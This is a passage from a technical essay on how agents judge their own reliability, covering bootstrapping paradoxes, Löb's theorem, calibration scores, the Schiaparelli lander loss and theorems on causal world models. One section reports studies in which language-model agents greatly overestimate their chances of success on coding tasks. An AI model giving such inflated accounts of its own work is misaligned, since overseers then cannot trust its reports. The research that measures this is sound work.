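Millican's main objection is that nothing obliges us to keep questioning our estimates of our own reliability. If a wrong solution to an equation will cost you $1,000 and your record with such equations is 95% correct, insurance against a mistake is worth up to $50. If you recheck your record and find that it is really 97%, the insurance is worth up to $30. To go one level further, you would need a record of how accurate your past estimates of your own accuracy were, and hardly anyone has one. A robot can keep such a record by comparing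 its stated probabilities with results. Above that level it soon runs out of data, and further doubt without new data gives it no reason to change its estimates.

### The gauge that confirms itself

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, who has never checked whether her petrol gauge works, although it does. Titelbaum sets out Roxanne's reasoning in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Each day she sees that the gauge reads full, concludes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge is right on this occasion. After many days she has a perfect record for the gauge and concludes that it is reliable.

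Vogel meant this as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are both reliable, so each of her daily beliefs seems to be justified under the theory. The conclusion that follows from them then seems justified too, even though she has compared the gauge only with itself.

A robot could easily make the same mistake. It reads its voltage sensor, works out its charge from the reading, and records whether the two match. After 100 readings, AERA's formula would give the sensor a score of 100/101, or 0.99, even if the sensor were stuck at 12 volts.

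Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the trouble spreads well beyond reliabilism, to any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. He calls this the problem of easy knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses a case in which someone sees that a table is red. From this they conclude that it isn't a white table under red lights, even though they haven't checked the lights.

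If we must know which of our sources are reliable before we can learn anything from them, we face the ancient problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that we can't find out which sources are reliable without first learning something from them.

Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to trust a few basic faculties, such as perception, without evidence, but that we need evidence to trust a petrol gauge. Designers must similarly let a robot trust some sources at the start, so that it has something to check others against. AERA goes much further than Wright by giving every sensor reading a likelihood of 1.

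Another option is to deny that we are justified in believing whatever follows from our justified beliefs. Roxanne may be justified in thinking that the tank is full when the alternatives are that it is half full or empty. Once she asks whether the gauge works, she also has to consider that it may be broken, which her readings can't rule out. This view describes her mistake well, but for an agent that reasons in chains, it has the same drawback as Nozick's standard.

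Douven and Kelp (2013) argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that modest restrictions on bootstrapping are enough to save reliabilism. Becker (2013) argues in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge* that the problem comes from too crude an idea of what "reliable" means.

Titelbaum's diagnosis is the most useful for an engineer. He objects to what he calls no-lose investigations, in which someone starts without justification for a claim, knows that the investigation can't count against it, and knows that if the claim is true they will end up justified in believing it. In his example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to spend the evening describing his conquests, truthfully if he has any and making up convincing ones if he hasn't. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so they shouldn't persuade him that the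 rumour is true, even if the stories are.

Vogel had considered this diagnosis and found a possible counterexample. The process by which I conclude that I am conscious could never lead me to conclude that I'm not, yet it seems perfectly reliable. Titelbaum replies that nobody starts investigating whether they are conscious without already having justification for the answer. Roxanne does start her investigation without such justification, which distinguishes her case from Vogel's.

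### Checks that can disagree

Probability theory gives the same result. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that its voltage sensor works. It can compare the sensor's reading with its own estimate of the charge, which came from that sensor, or with a separate meter. The meter agrees with the sensor 98% of the time if the sensor works and 30% of the time if it is faulty.

| Check | Belief that the sensor works, after agreement | After disagreement |
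|---|---|---|
| the robot's own charge estimate | 0.90 | can't happen |
| a separate meter | 0.97 | 0.20 |

The robot should expect the meter to agree 91.2% of the time. The average of its two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely they are, is 0.912 × 0.967 + 0.088 × 0.205, which is 0.90 again. A robot with consistent probabilities can't expect any check to raise its confidence on average, so if no result could lower its confidence, no result can raise it either.

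A check must be able to contradict what it checks if the suspected fault is present. Comparing two sensors that share a corroded terminal can't reveal the corrosion, because it affects both readings. Putting a crate in the corridor can reveal that a video feed is a replayed recording, because the crate won't appear in it.

Hume writes that merchants don't rely only on the skill of their accountants, because the structure of their accounts gives them further security. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, every amount goes into two accounts, so entering it wrongly in one leaves totals that don't match.

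### Why an agent can't prove that its proofs are right

Löb's theorem (1955) implies that no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can check, can prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons by logical proof in such a system therefore can't avoid checking its reliability estimates by proving once and for all that its conclusions are true.

Write □P for "the system has a proof of P". The theorem concerns the statement □P → P, "if the system has a proof of P, then P is true". Löb showed that if the system can prove this statement, it can also prove P itself. The argument goes as follows:

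1. Using a method of Kurt Gödel's, construct a sentence Q that is provably equivalent to □Q → P, "if Q has a proof, then P".
2. Suppose that Q had a proof. The system could then prove □Q → P, and by checking the proof of Q it could also prove □Q. Together these give P. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □Q → □P.
3. By assumption, it also proves □P → P. Combining the two gives □Q → P.
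4. That is equivalent to Q, so the system has now proved Q.
5. It can check that proof, which gives □Q, and with step 3 it gets P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". A system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that its proofs can be trusted even in this one case, let alone in general.

This becomes a practical problem when a proof-based agent has to rely on its own later reasoning. Suppose tonight's planner wants to leave the choice of route to tomorrow's planner, which uses the same proof system and takes only routes it has proved safe. Tonight's planner would have to prove, for each route, that if tomorrow's planner proves the route safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for routes it can already prove safe tonight, so it gains nothing by waiting. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey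 of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the Löbian obstacle and counts it among the difficulties an agent faces in building a more capable successor.

Despite Löb's theorem, an agent can still prove ordinary statements and act on them, and a stronger system can prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes about arithmetic. An agent can also be very confident in its own reasoning and measure how often that reasoning has worked. The theorem doesn't apply to the robot's 0.85 because that number is a success rate.

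*Embedded Agency* also describes a stranger consequence, in which an agent that knows its own program takes $5 when it could have taken $10. The agent looks for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more. If it proved the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. The agent can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself, and with enough time to search, it takes the $5.

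An ordinary learner can end up in a similar position without using logic. For example, a low starting score can keep the robot from ever trying the service lift. The survey suggests giving every action a small probability of being taken, so that the agent can learn what the neglected ones do.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a weaker form of self-trust that an agent can have. Their method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. Its defining condition is that, if these probabilities are used as prices for bets, no betting strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

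A method that meets this condition comes to trust its later probabilities. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 0.90, it gives the statement a probability of about 0.90 or more now:

P_now(S | P_later(S) > 0.90) ≳ 0.90

This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because it allows the later self to be wrong about one time in ten. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful limit on how long that takes. Their algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it deals only with mathematical statements. To check its estimates about corridors, the robot has to compare what it predicted with what happened.

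### Comparing stated probabilities with results

The robot should record each prediction before it sets off, with the probability, the context and a deadline. If it hasn't arrived by the deadline, the trip counts as a failure, so trips that end with a flat battery stay in the log.

Next, the robot compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, separately for each context. Suppose it has stated 0.85 before every one of 300 trips:

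| Corridor | Trips | Stated probability | Arrivals | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 200 | 0.85 | 194 | 0.97 |
| crowded | 100 | 0.85 | 60 | 0.60 |
| all trips | 300 | 0.85 | 254 | 0.85 |

The bottom row looks perfect, yet the robot is wrong about every kind of trip that it makes.

Two common scores summarise such a table. Expected calibration error groups predictions by stated probability and averages the gap between the stated and observed values, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better for both. Here are the scores of three robots that make the same 300 trips:

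| Stated when empty | Stated when crowded | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.130 |
| 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.099 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.107 |

The robot in the last row is overconfident in both contexts, so it has the worst calibration error, but it is more useful than the robot that always states 0.85. If calling the caretaker works 80% of the time, the overconfident robot will rightly call him when the corridor is crowded, while the other, which has no calibration error, will set off into the crowd because 0.85 is higher than 80%. Anyone who reports calibration error should therefore include the Brier score, or at least split the results by context.

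The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true probability is p and the agent states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. For a robot that faces a crowd, where the true probability is 0.60, stating 0.85 raises the expected score from 0.24 to about 0.30, which is worse.

In a small sample, the observed success rate can differ from the true rate by chance. A robot with a true arrival rate of 0.85 will arrive on at least 14 of 20 trips about 98% of the time, so 16 arrivals are no reason to change an estimate of 0.85. If it arrives on only 60 of 100 trips, that is clearly a reason to change the estimate.

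All of this assumes that the robot knows whether it arrived and charged. To check that, it needs an instrument that fails for different reasons than its own sensors do. The electricity meter on the dock's supply is a good choice, since dirt on the robot's camera or a corroded battery terminal won't affect it. Suppose that in 100 dockings, the voltage sensor indicates a full charge 90 times, but the meter shows that the dock delivered one only 84 times. In at least six dockings, one of the instruments was wrong. The totals don't show which, so someone has to inspect both before changing the charging link's reliability estimate of 0.90.

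### How well language-model agents predict their own success

Researchers have run similar comparisons on agents built from large language models, which can state a probability of success in words. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One agent wrote a code change, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the change was correct. The estimating agents could read the code but couldn't see the test results.

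| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after reading the change | Discrimination before the attempt | Discrimination after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination is the probability that a successful attempt got a higher estimate than a failed one, so guessing would score 0.50. All three models were very overconfident, and their estimates barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. The models did slightly worse after seeing the finished change than before the attempt. With only 100 tasks, those differences could be due to chance, although they were in the same direction for every model.

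Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance to a one-line fix that turned out to fail, while the reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still drop the new field and gave it 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad changes by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues found that simply rescaling that model's original estimates cut its calibration error to 0.01, but such a low error doesn't make the estimates useful. Like the robot that always states 0.85, an agent that gave every task a 35% chance would also be well calibrated, and nobody could use its estimates to decide which changes to inspect.

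Agreement between the models was also poor evidence that their predictions were right. Before the attempts, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting instruction, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

It isn't clear that agents judge their chances better as they work. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much on the tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on another set of programming tasks, in which models reported their confidence after every use of a tool. Most of the OpenAI models became slightly better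 at telling success from failure, while the Claude models became worse at it and more overconfident. Claude models became worse at telling success from failure in both experiments, but their confidence fell in the first and rose in the second, perhaps because the experiments used different models and instructions.

Training can improve an agent's calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. Each statement earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², or one minus the Brier score, where c was the stated probability and Y was the final outcome of the attempt (1 for success, 0 for failure). In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

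Part of an agent's apparent foresight can come from the step number, because a long-running attempt is probably failing. Hathidara tested this on recorded attempts in three environments. After training, the model's confidence had a discrimination of 0.68 to 0.85. A formula that used only the step number and output length did at least as well in two of the three environments. With both factors removed, the trained model's confidence still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to guessing.

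In the live tests, the trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task. A similar weakness in the robot would mean knowing that crowded corridors are difficult without noticing that tonight's trip is going wrong. Each live version of the training ran only once, on a small model, so the size of the improvement could be quite different elsewhere.

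## Finding a broken link and acting on it

Suppose builders close the main lift, and the reliability of the robot's travel link falls from 0.85 to 0.60. That is below the threshold θ of 0.80, so the chain from the voltage reading to the inspection is broken. Talevi holds that the robot can no longer use the chain to direct its actions. He compares the chain to an audio jack, where a break at any point stops the whole signal.

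The robot still has two valid partial chains:

- **From perception:** the voltage reading is low, so the charge is low.
- **From the goal:** to go on inspecting, the robot needs a charged battery, and for that it has to be docked.

To repair the chain, the agent needs a model that leads from a low charge to being docked, such as a route that uses the service lift. Resuming the search backward from "docked" would never find the caretaker's cable, because the cable makes docking unnecessary. But Talevi's full procedure also starts a new search from the reading each time it runs, and that search could find the cable.

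If the chain was already incomplete, the robot loses more of it. Suppose the robot had worked back from "inspecting" as far as "docked" when the charging link failed. Talevi then discards everything from the failed model to the unfinished end of the chain, so "docked" is no longer a subgoal and only the step from "charged" to "inspecting" remains.

The robot may not have a replacement model in memory. Talevi expects an agent to have no causal connection to the goal for most of its time on a task, so he wants a second process to generate hypotheses alongside the search. He leaves its design out of his thesis. AERA's method of building models from surprising events is one candidate.

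### Locating the break

This kind of repair works only if the robot knows which link failed. If it can observe every intermediate state, the first prediction that doesn't come true shows which link failed. If it knows only that the inspection never resumed, it has to use its records to estimate which link failed. With the original four reliabilities and independent failures, the travel link fails in 55% of failed runs, the charging link in 37%, the resumption link in 11% and the reading link in 7%. These add up to more than 100% because more than one link can fail in the same run. The robot should check the travel link first, but blaming it without checking would be wrong nearly half the time.

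The remaining links may also need checking. If a power cut stopped the lift, it probably stopped the dock too, so a new route to the dock won't help.

A link's score can also drop below the threshold by chance. Suppose the robot applies AERA's formula to its latest 20 trips. If the true rate is still 0.85, the score will be below 0.80 about 35% of the time, and the robot will keep abandoning a route that works as well as before. It could instead declare the link broken only below 0.70 and restore it at 0.80. A sound link would then score below 0.70 only 7% of the time, but the robot would be slower to detect a real failure. After 20 trips at a true rate of 0.60, the score would have an 87% chance of being below 0.70, compared with a 98% chance of being below 0.80.

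Thórisson and Talevi add that when an agent predicts a disturbance, it may need a new goal of checking later whether the prediction came true. For example, a robot that expects the lift to reopen on Friday should test it that day.

### How reliable is reliable enough

If the travel link were at 0.79 and the robot had no other way to recharge, it would be foolish to let the battery run out because θ is 0.80. Whether a plan is good enough depends on what success and failure are worth. Let G be the gain from success and L the loss from failure, both compared with what would happen if the robot did nothing. If the chain holds with probability R, acting pays on average when

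R × G > (1 − R) × L, which means L/G < R/(1 − R)

The robot's original chain had a reliability of 0.73, the product of its four links, so acting pays only if the loss from failure is less than about 2.7 times the gain from success. The same formula gives the reliability that a particular decision needs, which is L/(L + G). Suppose a successful recharge is worth 10 points:

| Result of failure | Loss | Chain reliability needed | Should the robot go at 0.73? |
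|---|---|---|---|
| the caretaker has to bring a cable | 5 | 0.33 | yes |
| the robot misses a day's inspections | 20 | 0.67 | yes |
| the robot blocks the only lift | 40 | 0.80 | no |
| the robot blocks the fire exit | 190 | 0.95 | no |

A threshold of 0.80 for the whole chain is therefore right only when the loss from failure is four times the gain from success. The definition of grounded knowledge applies 0.80 to each link instead, which doesn't correspond to any particular ratio because the chain's reliability also depends on the number of links.

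The comparison with doing nothing is easy to get wrong, because a robot that stays where it is with a low battery will soon be stranded anyway. If being stranded in the lift lobby is no worse than being stranded where it is, L is 0, and even a chain with a reliability of 0.30 is worth trying. A plan can pass this test without being the best one, so the robot should also compare it with its other plans, such as calling the caretaker.

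Designers could attach the threshold to the goal instead of the model. The same chain would then be reliable enough for a trip through an empty basement but too weak for one past the fire exit. The robot's knowledge would be grounded for one purpose and not the other, much as some philosophers, including Jason Stanley, hold that whether a person knows something depends on what is at stake for her. A fixed threshold saves designers from having to quantify the harm of blocking a fire exit, but a few classes of goal, each with its own threshold, would keep most of that convenience.

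### Which link to improve

When a chain isn't reliable enough for the stakes, an engineer can try to improve one of its links. If link reliabilities multiply, raising link i by a small amount d raises the chain's reliability by

d × R/rᵢ

Improving a link's reliability by a given amount helps the whole chain most when that link is the least reliable one. For example, raising the travel link from 0.85 to 0.95 raises the chain's reliability from 0.73 to 0.81.

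The advantage is smaller than it may seem. Raising the charging link by the same 0.10, from 0.90 to 1, would also give a chain reliability of 0.81, and the two results differ only in the third decimal place. The stronger reason to start with the weakest link is that it usually has the most room for improvement:

| Link | Chain reliability after adding 0.02 to the link | After halving the link's failures | After removing all its failures |
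|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (0.98) | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.742 |
| Travel (0.85) | 0.744 | 0.791 | 0.856 |
| Charging (0.90) | 0.743 | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Resumption (0.97) | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.750 |

The weakest-link rule correctly identifies which link to repair first, though it overrates the chain as a whole. Its score doesn't reflect the benefit of repairing any other link. For example, making the charging link perfect would leave the score at 0.85.

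Cost can change which link to fix first. If a locked cover stops the staff from unplugging the dock and raises the charging link to 0.98, the chain rises to 0.79. A new navigation system would raise the chain to 0.81, but the cover is probably a better purchase because it costs less.

The order also depends on where each failure leaves the robot. A failed trip may leave it blocking a corridor, while a failed charge leaves it at the dock, where the caretaker can easily find it. That makes the travel link even more important. But in a building where a faulty dock could start a fire, the engineer should work on the dock first, even though its link is the more reliable of the two.

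### The loss of Schiaparelli

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli test lander on Mars because the onboard software misjudged which way the lander was pointing. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the findings of the board of inquiry, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired as ESA's Inspector General.

Schiaparelli ran a fixed program. It didn't learn its models or keep records of their reliability, so its loss is not a test of the chain definition. But its software did connect present measurements to a goal, a soft landing, through a series of causal assumptions:

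1. Rotation: the motion sensor's readings show how fast the lander is turning.
2. Attitude: adding up those turns shows which way the lander is pointing.
3. Altitude: the attitude and the radar's distance to the ground together give the height.
4. Descent: releasing the parachute and firing the thrusters at the right height brings the lander down gently.

The times below come mainly from the inquiry. The first two altitudes come from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

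| Time (UTC) | Event | Altitude, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | the parachute deploys | 12 km |
| 14:45:24 | the motion sensor reaches its limit | |
| 14:46:03 | the heat shield drops away | 7.8 km |
| 14:46:19 | the radar comes on | |
| 14:46:46 | the software accepts the radar data despite a failed check | |
| 14:46:49 | the lander releases its back shell and parachute | |
| 14:46:51 | the thrusters start | |
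| 14:46:54 | the thrusters stop | about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | the lander hits the ground | 0 |

*ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) puts the release of the back shell three seconds earlier, which doesn't change the explanation.

The parachute made the lander swing faster than the motion sensor could measure. Aboudan and colleagues give the sensor's limit as about 187.5 degrees per second. At the limit, the sensor set a warning flag, and while the flag was on, the software estimated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The flag stayed on for about a second, and the error grew to about 165 degrees, so the software's estimate had the lander almost upside down.

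The engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured its duration when they accepted the sensor. At 187.5 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would have added an error of about 3 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the landing would probably have succeeded with a flag that short.

The wrong attitude estimate did no visible harm until the radar came on. For a radar beam along the lander's axis, the altitude is roughly the measured distance times the cosine of the tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so from a distance of 4 kilometres the software calculated an altitude of −3.9 kilometres, which is far below the surface.

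The lander released its parachute because its estimated altitude was negative, which was below the release limit. The negative altitude also immediately met the condition for stopping the thrusters, which was based on the lander's combined energy of height and speed. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the lander hit the surface at about 540 kilometres per hour.

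Only the first link had failed. The software added up the turns, calculated the altitude and applied its landing rules as designed, and each step passed on the error from the one before. A good record for the motion sensor would not have helped, because the link was reliable only while the rotation stayed within the sensor's range. The rotation had gone outside that range, as the flag showed at the time.

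### The check that failed

The software detected that the radar's measurements disagreed with the motion sensor's for more than five seconds. It accepted the radar data anyway because the designers, who had planned for a faulty radar but not for a wrong attitude estimate, had reasoned that the lander couldn't land without the radar.

Their reasoning resembles the argument that a stranded robot should try even a poor plan. Using doubtful data can't make things worse if the only alternative is a certain crash. But another option was to keep the radar data and discard the attitude data. The software accepted the radar data 79 seconds before the planned touchdown, while the lander was still descending steadily under its parachute.

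The disagreement alone didn't show whether the radar or the attitude was wrong. A check on the sign of the altitude would have exposed the fault immediately, since a lander under a parachute can't be below the ground. The radar echoes were further evidence, because a lander that was nearly upside down wouldn't have received them from the surface. The board recommended several checks of this kind:

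- Check that the attitude is plausible.
- Check that the altitude isn't negative.
- Check that the altitude hasn't changed impossibly fast, for example from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second.
- Check that the downward acceleration in the final descent isn't greater than gravity.
- Compare the altitude and acceleration with the timeline predicted before the flight.

Rejecting the negative altitude would not have been enough to land Schiaparelli, because the lander also needed another way to work out its height. The board thought the radar could have supplied the lander's tilt, and recommended backup modes for landing with degraded data. In Talevi's terms, the half of the chain from a correct altitude to a soft landing was still sound, and the radar could have provided a new link to it. The board said only that this could "potentially" have achieved a landing, and no flight has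 tested it.

A learning agent that relied on success counts would have had the same difficulty, because Schiaparelli made only one landing. The lander's designers relied on simulations, which left out how a parachute's open area pulsates at supersonic speed. Some of those simulations still showed rotation above 150 degrees per second, but nobody then tested the worst conditions together. The board recommended such worst-case analysis and asked equipment suppliers to validate the mathematical models of their own products. This advice seems right for any agent that gets only one attempt, because its designers have to find the limits of each link before it acts.

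### Signs of a broken link

Some signs of a broken link are visible to the agent, while others are easier for an observer to notice:

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor is at the end of its range, or its reading never changes | The reading no longer follows the situation | Treat the reading as missing and use another source |
| A value is impossible, such as a negative altitude | An earlier link has failed | Reject the value and everything derived from it, then trace its inputs back |
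| A value changes faster than it physically could | A bad measurement or a wrong estimate | Keep the last good estimate for a short time, with growing uncertainty, and measure again |
| Two sources disagree | Either one may be wrong | Doubt both until a third source or a physical limit settles it |
| An expected state doesn't occur in time | The link that should have produced it has failed | Stop the plan there, keep the two partial chains and look for a replacement |
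| A link's recent success rate falls | Its conditions have changed | Find out when it still works, and use it only where the stakes allow |
| The links pass separately, but the whole chain often fails | A shared fault, or records from the wrong conditions | Count complete runs and look for failures that occur together |
| The goal comes about although a link failed | The agent has no model of another cause | Don't credit the link, and look for the other cause |
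| The agent keeps repeating a step that fails | It doesn't detect or record the failures | Stop it and compare its log with an independent record |

The last sign mainly helps observers, because a robot that mistakes each near miss for a successful docking has no reason to think it is repeating a failure.

Checks can also raise false alarms. Schiaparelli's guidance software produced new estimates 100 times a second. A check that gave a false alarm once in 10,000 estimates would do so about every 100 seconds, or three times during the descent. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the agent wait for several alarms in a row before it acts, if the delay is safe. They can also choose limits that a healthy system almost never crosses. Even the limit on negative altitude needs a small margin, because ordinary noise could produce a reading of −0.3 metres just before touchdown, though not one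 of −3.9 kilometres.

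## Testing from outside whether an agent has the causal models it needs

Suppose an engineer buys a robot with a sealed controller. She can't read its causal models or its success counts, but she can give it tasks, change things in the building and watch how it responds. Several theorems describe when behaviour alone reveals that an agent has learned how its environment works, and some show how to infer what it has learned.

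### The good regulator theorem

An early result of this kind comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), a paper in cybernetics, the study of control and communication. A regulator responds to a system to control an outcome. The system's state S and the regulator's response R together determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is 0 when the outcome is always the same.

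They prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same state in the same way, so that R = h(S) for some function h. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in one state, a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so this regulator isn't one of the most successful.
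2. In each state, all the responses of a most successful regulator must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the rest without losing anything.

Suppose the voltage supplied to the robot's dock is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The best charger steps it down when it is too high and up when it is too low. By Conant and Ashby's definition, that rule is a model of the supply, although nobody could use it to predict tomorrow's voltage.

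The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby point out that regulators that aren't models can be just as successful, though they describe them as unnecessarily complex. The function h can also give the same response in every state, which requires no knowledge of the system. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the theorem's concept of an internal model is so broad that it covers systems that don't use one. If so, the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models.

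Low entropy is also a poor measure of success. If the robot reaches its dock on 85 trips out of 100, the entropy of the outcome is 0.61 bits. If it never moves and its battery always runs out, the entropy is 0, so it counts as the better regulator. One reader defended the theorem by saying that "good" here means good at keeping the outcome regular. Conant and Ashby do define it that way, but most people who quote the title have something else in mind.

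### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, set out a stronger version in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator first receives some data X about the system and stores a summary M. Later it receives a second input Y, which determines the task, and has to act using only M and Y.

According to a summary in the discussion below *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, if the regulator acts optimally, M must contain everything in X that any of the tasks requires. If the tasks are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data support different beliefs about the system, at least one task calls for different actions, then M must contain the full probability distribution over the system's states given X. If M also contains nothing unnecessary, it contains exactly that distribution.

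For example, the robot might look down the corridor in the morning and store something about its chance of reaching the dock that afternoon. If its only task is to choose between making the trip and waiting for a caretaker who comes 80% of the time, it needs to store only whether its chance is above 80%. Chances of 85% and 97% lead to the same choice, so it can treat them alike. If it may also have to pass the fire exit, where it needs a chance of at least 95%, it has to distinguish between them. With enough different thresholds, it has to store the probability itself.

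Wentworth also deals with the problem of the motionless robot, by showing how to define Z so that minimising its entropy is the same as maximising expected utility. His version is an improvement, but it applies only to optimal regulators, and it concerns what information M contains, not how M is organised. In the comments, he writes that he is more interested in when a regulator's model has the same structure as its environment.

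### Learning from how an agent adapts to changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They measure how good the decisions are by regret, which is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy.

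The environment is a set of variables connected by causal arrows, each with a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision. The judge knows the utility function and can apply local interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or reversing it. She can also mix interventions, applying each with a chosen probability. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

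- The decision affects utility directly and doesn't change anything in the environment that affects utility. Forecasts usually satisfy this condition.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that at least some changes call for a different policy.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the robot forecasts each evening whether its dock will charge it, and earns a point if it is right. It should forecast success when the chance is above 0.50. As before, charging works on 98% of dark evenings and 82% of lit ones, and the cause may be either the staff or an overloaded circuit. The engineer can find out which explanation the robot's forecasts fit:

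1. She tells the robot that she will switch off the lights, and that with probability q she will also unplug the dock.
2. If p is the chance of a charge with the lights switched off and the dock left alone, the overall chance is (1 − q)p.
3. She asks for forecasts at higher and higher values of q until the robot stops forecasting success. At that point (1 − q)p = 0.50, so p = 0.50/(1 − q).
4. She does the same for switching the lights on.

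| What the robot has learned | Changes its forecast with lights switched off | Changes its forecast with lights switched on | Recovered chances of a charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| staff unplug the dock | q = 0.44 | q = 0.44 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| lights overload the circuit | q = 0.49 | q = 0.39 | 0.98 and 0.82 |

The robot can keep its regret low only by learning the right model. Suppose the staff are responsible, but the robot treats the lights as a cause. With the lights switched off and q at 0.48, it forecasts success and is right only 47% of the time, while forecasting failure would be right 53% of the time. To avoid such losses at every value of q, the robot has to change its forecast at the correct value of q.

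Richens and Everitt prove that an agent's optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions are enough to recover every causal arrow and probability among the variables that affect utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak arrows may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under such interventions. They measured how the errors in the recovered arrows and probabilities varied with the agent's regret in simulations of 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

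The test can't detect variables that have no effect on utility, so it would miss the robot's accurate but unused belief about humidity. This matches the chain definition, which also leaves that belief out. The theorem also has rare exceptions. If a variable makes an outcome more erratic without changing its average, it may never affect the best decision, in which case the agent's choices won't reveal it.

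The assumption about decisions is a more serious limitation for the robot, because setting off for the dock changes its position, which affects whether it recharges. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) gives the example of a controller that turns on a sprinkler. Turning it on changes how wet the lawn is, which affects the controller's utility, so the 2024 theorem doesn't apply. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theory to decisions that act through the environment and to sequences of decisions.

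Ceriscioli treats agents as a new source of data for causal discovery, which means learning causal structure. If an agent adapts well to changes in rainfall, its use of the sprinkler could reveal how rain and the time of year affect the lawn. This would be useful when an agent has more experience of a system than any person. But Ceriscioli says future research still needs to develop methods that work at scale and ways to find out what suboptimal agents believe. So far, the theory is more convincing in showing that certain agents must have causal knowledge than in showing how to extract it from a real agent.

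### Learning from how an agent pursues new goals

Changing the lights and the power supply may be impractical. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead leave the environment alone and change the agent's goal. (They first published the work under the title *General agents need world models*.)

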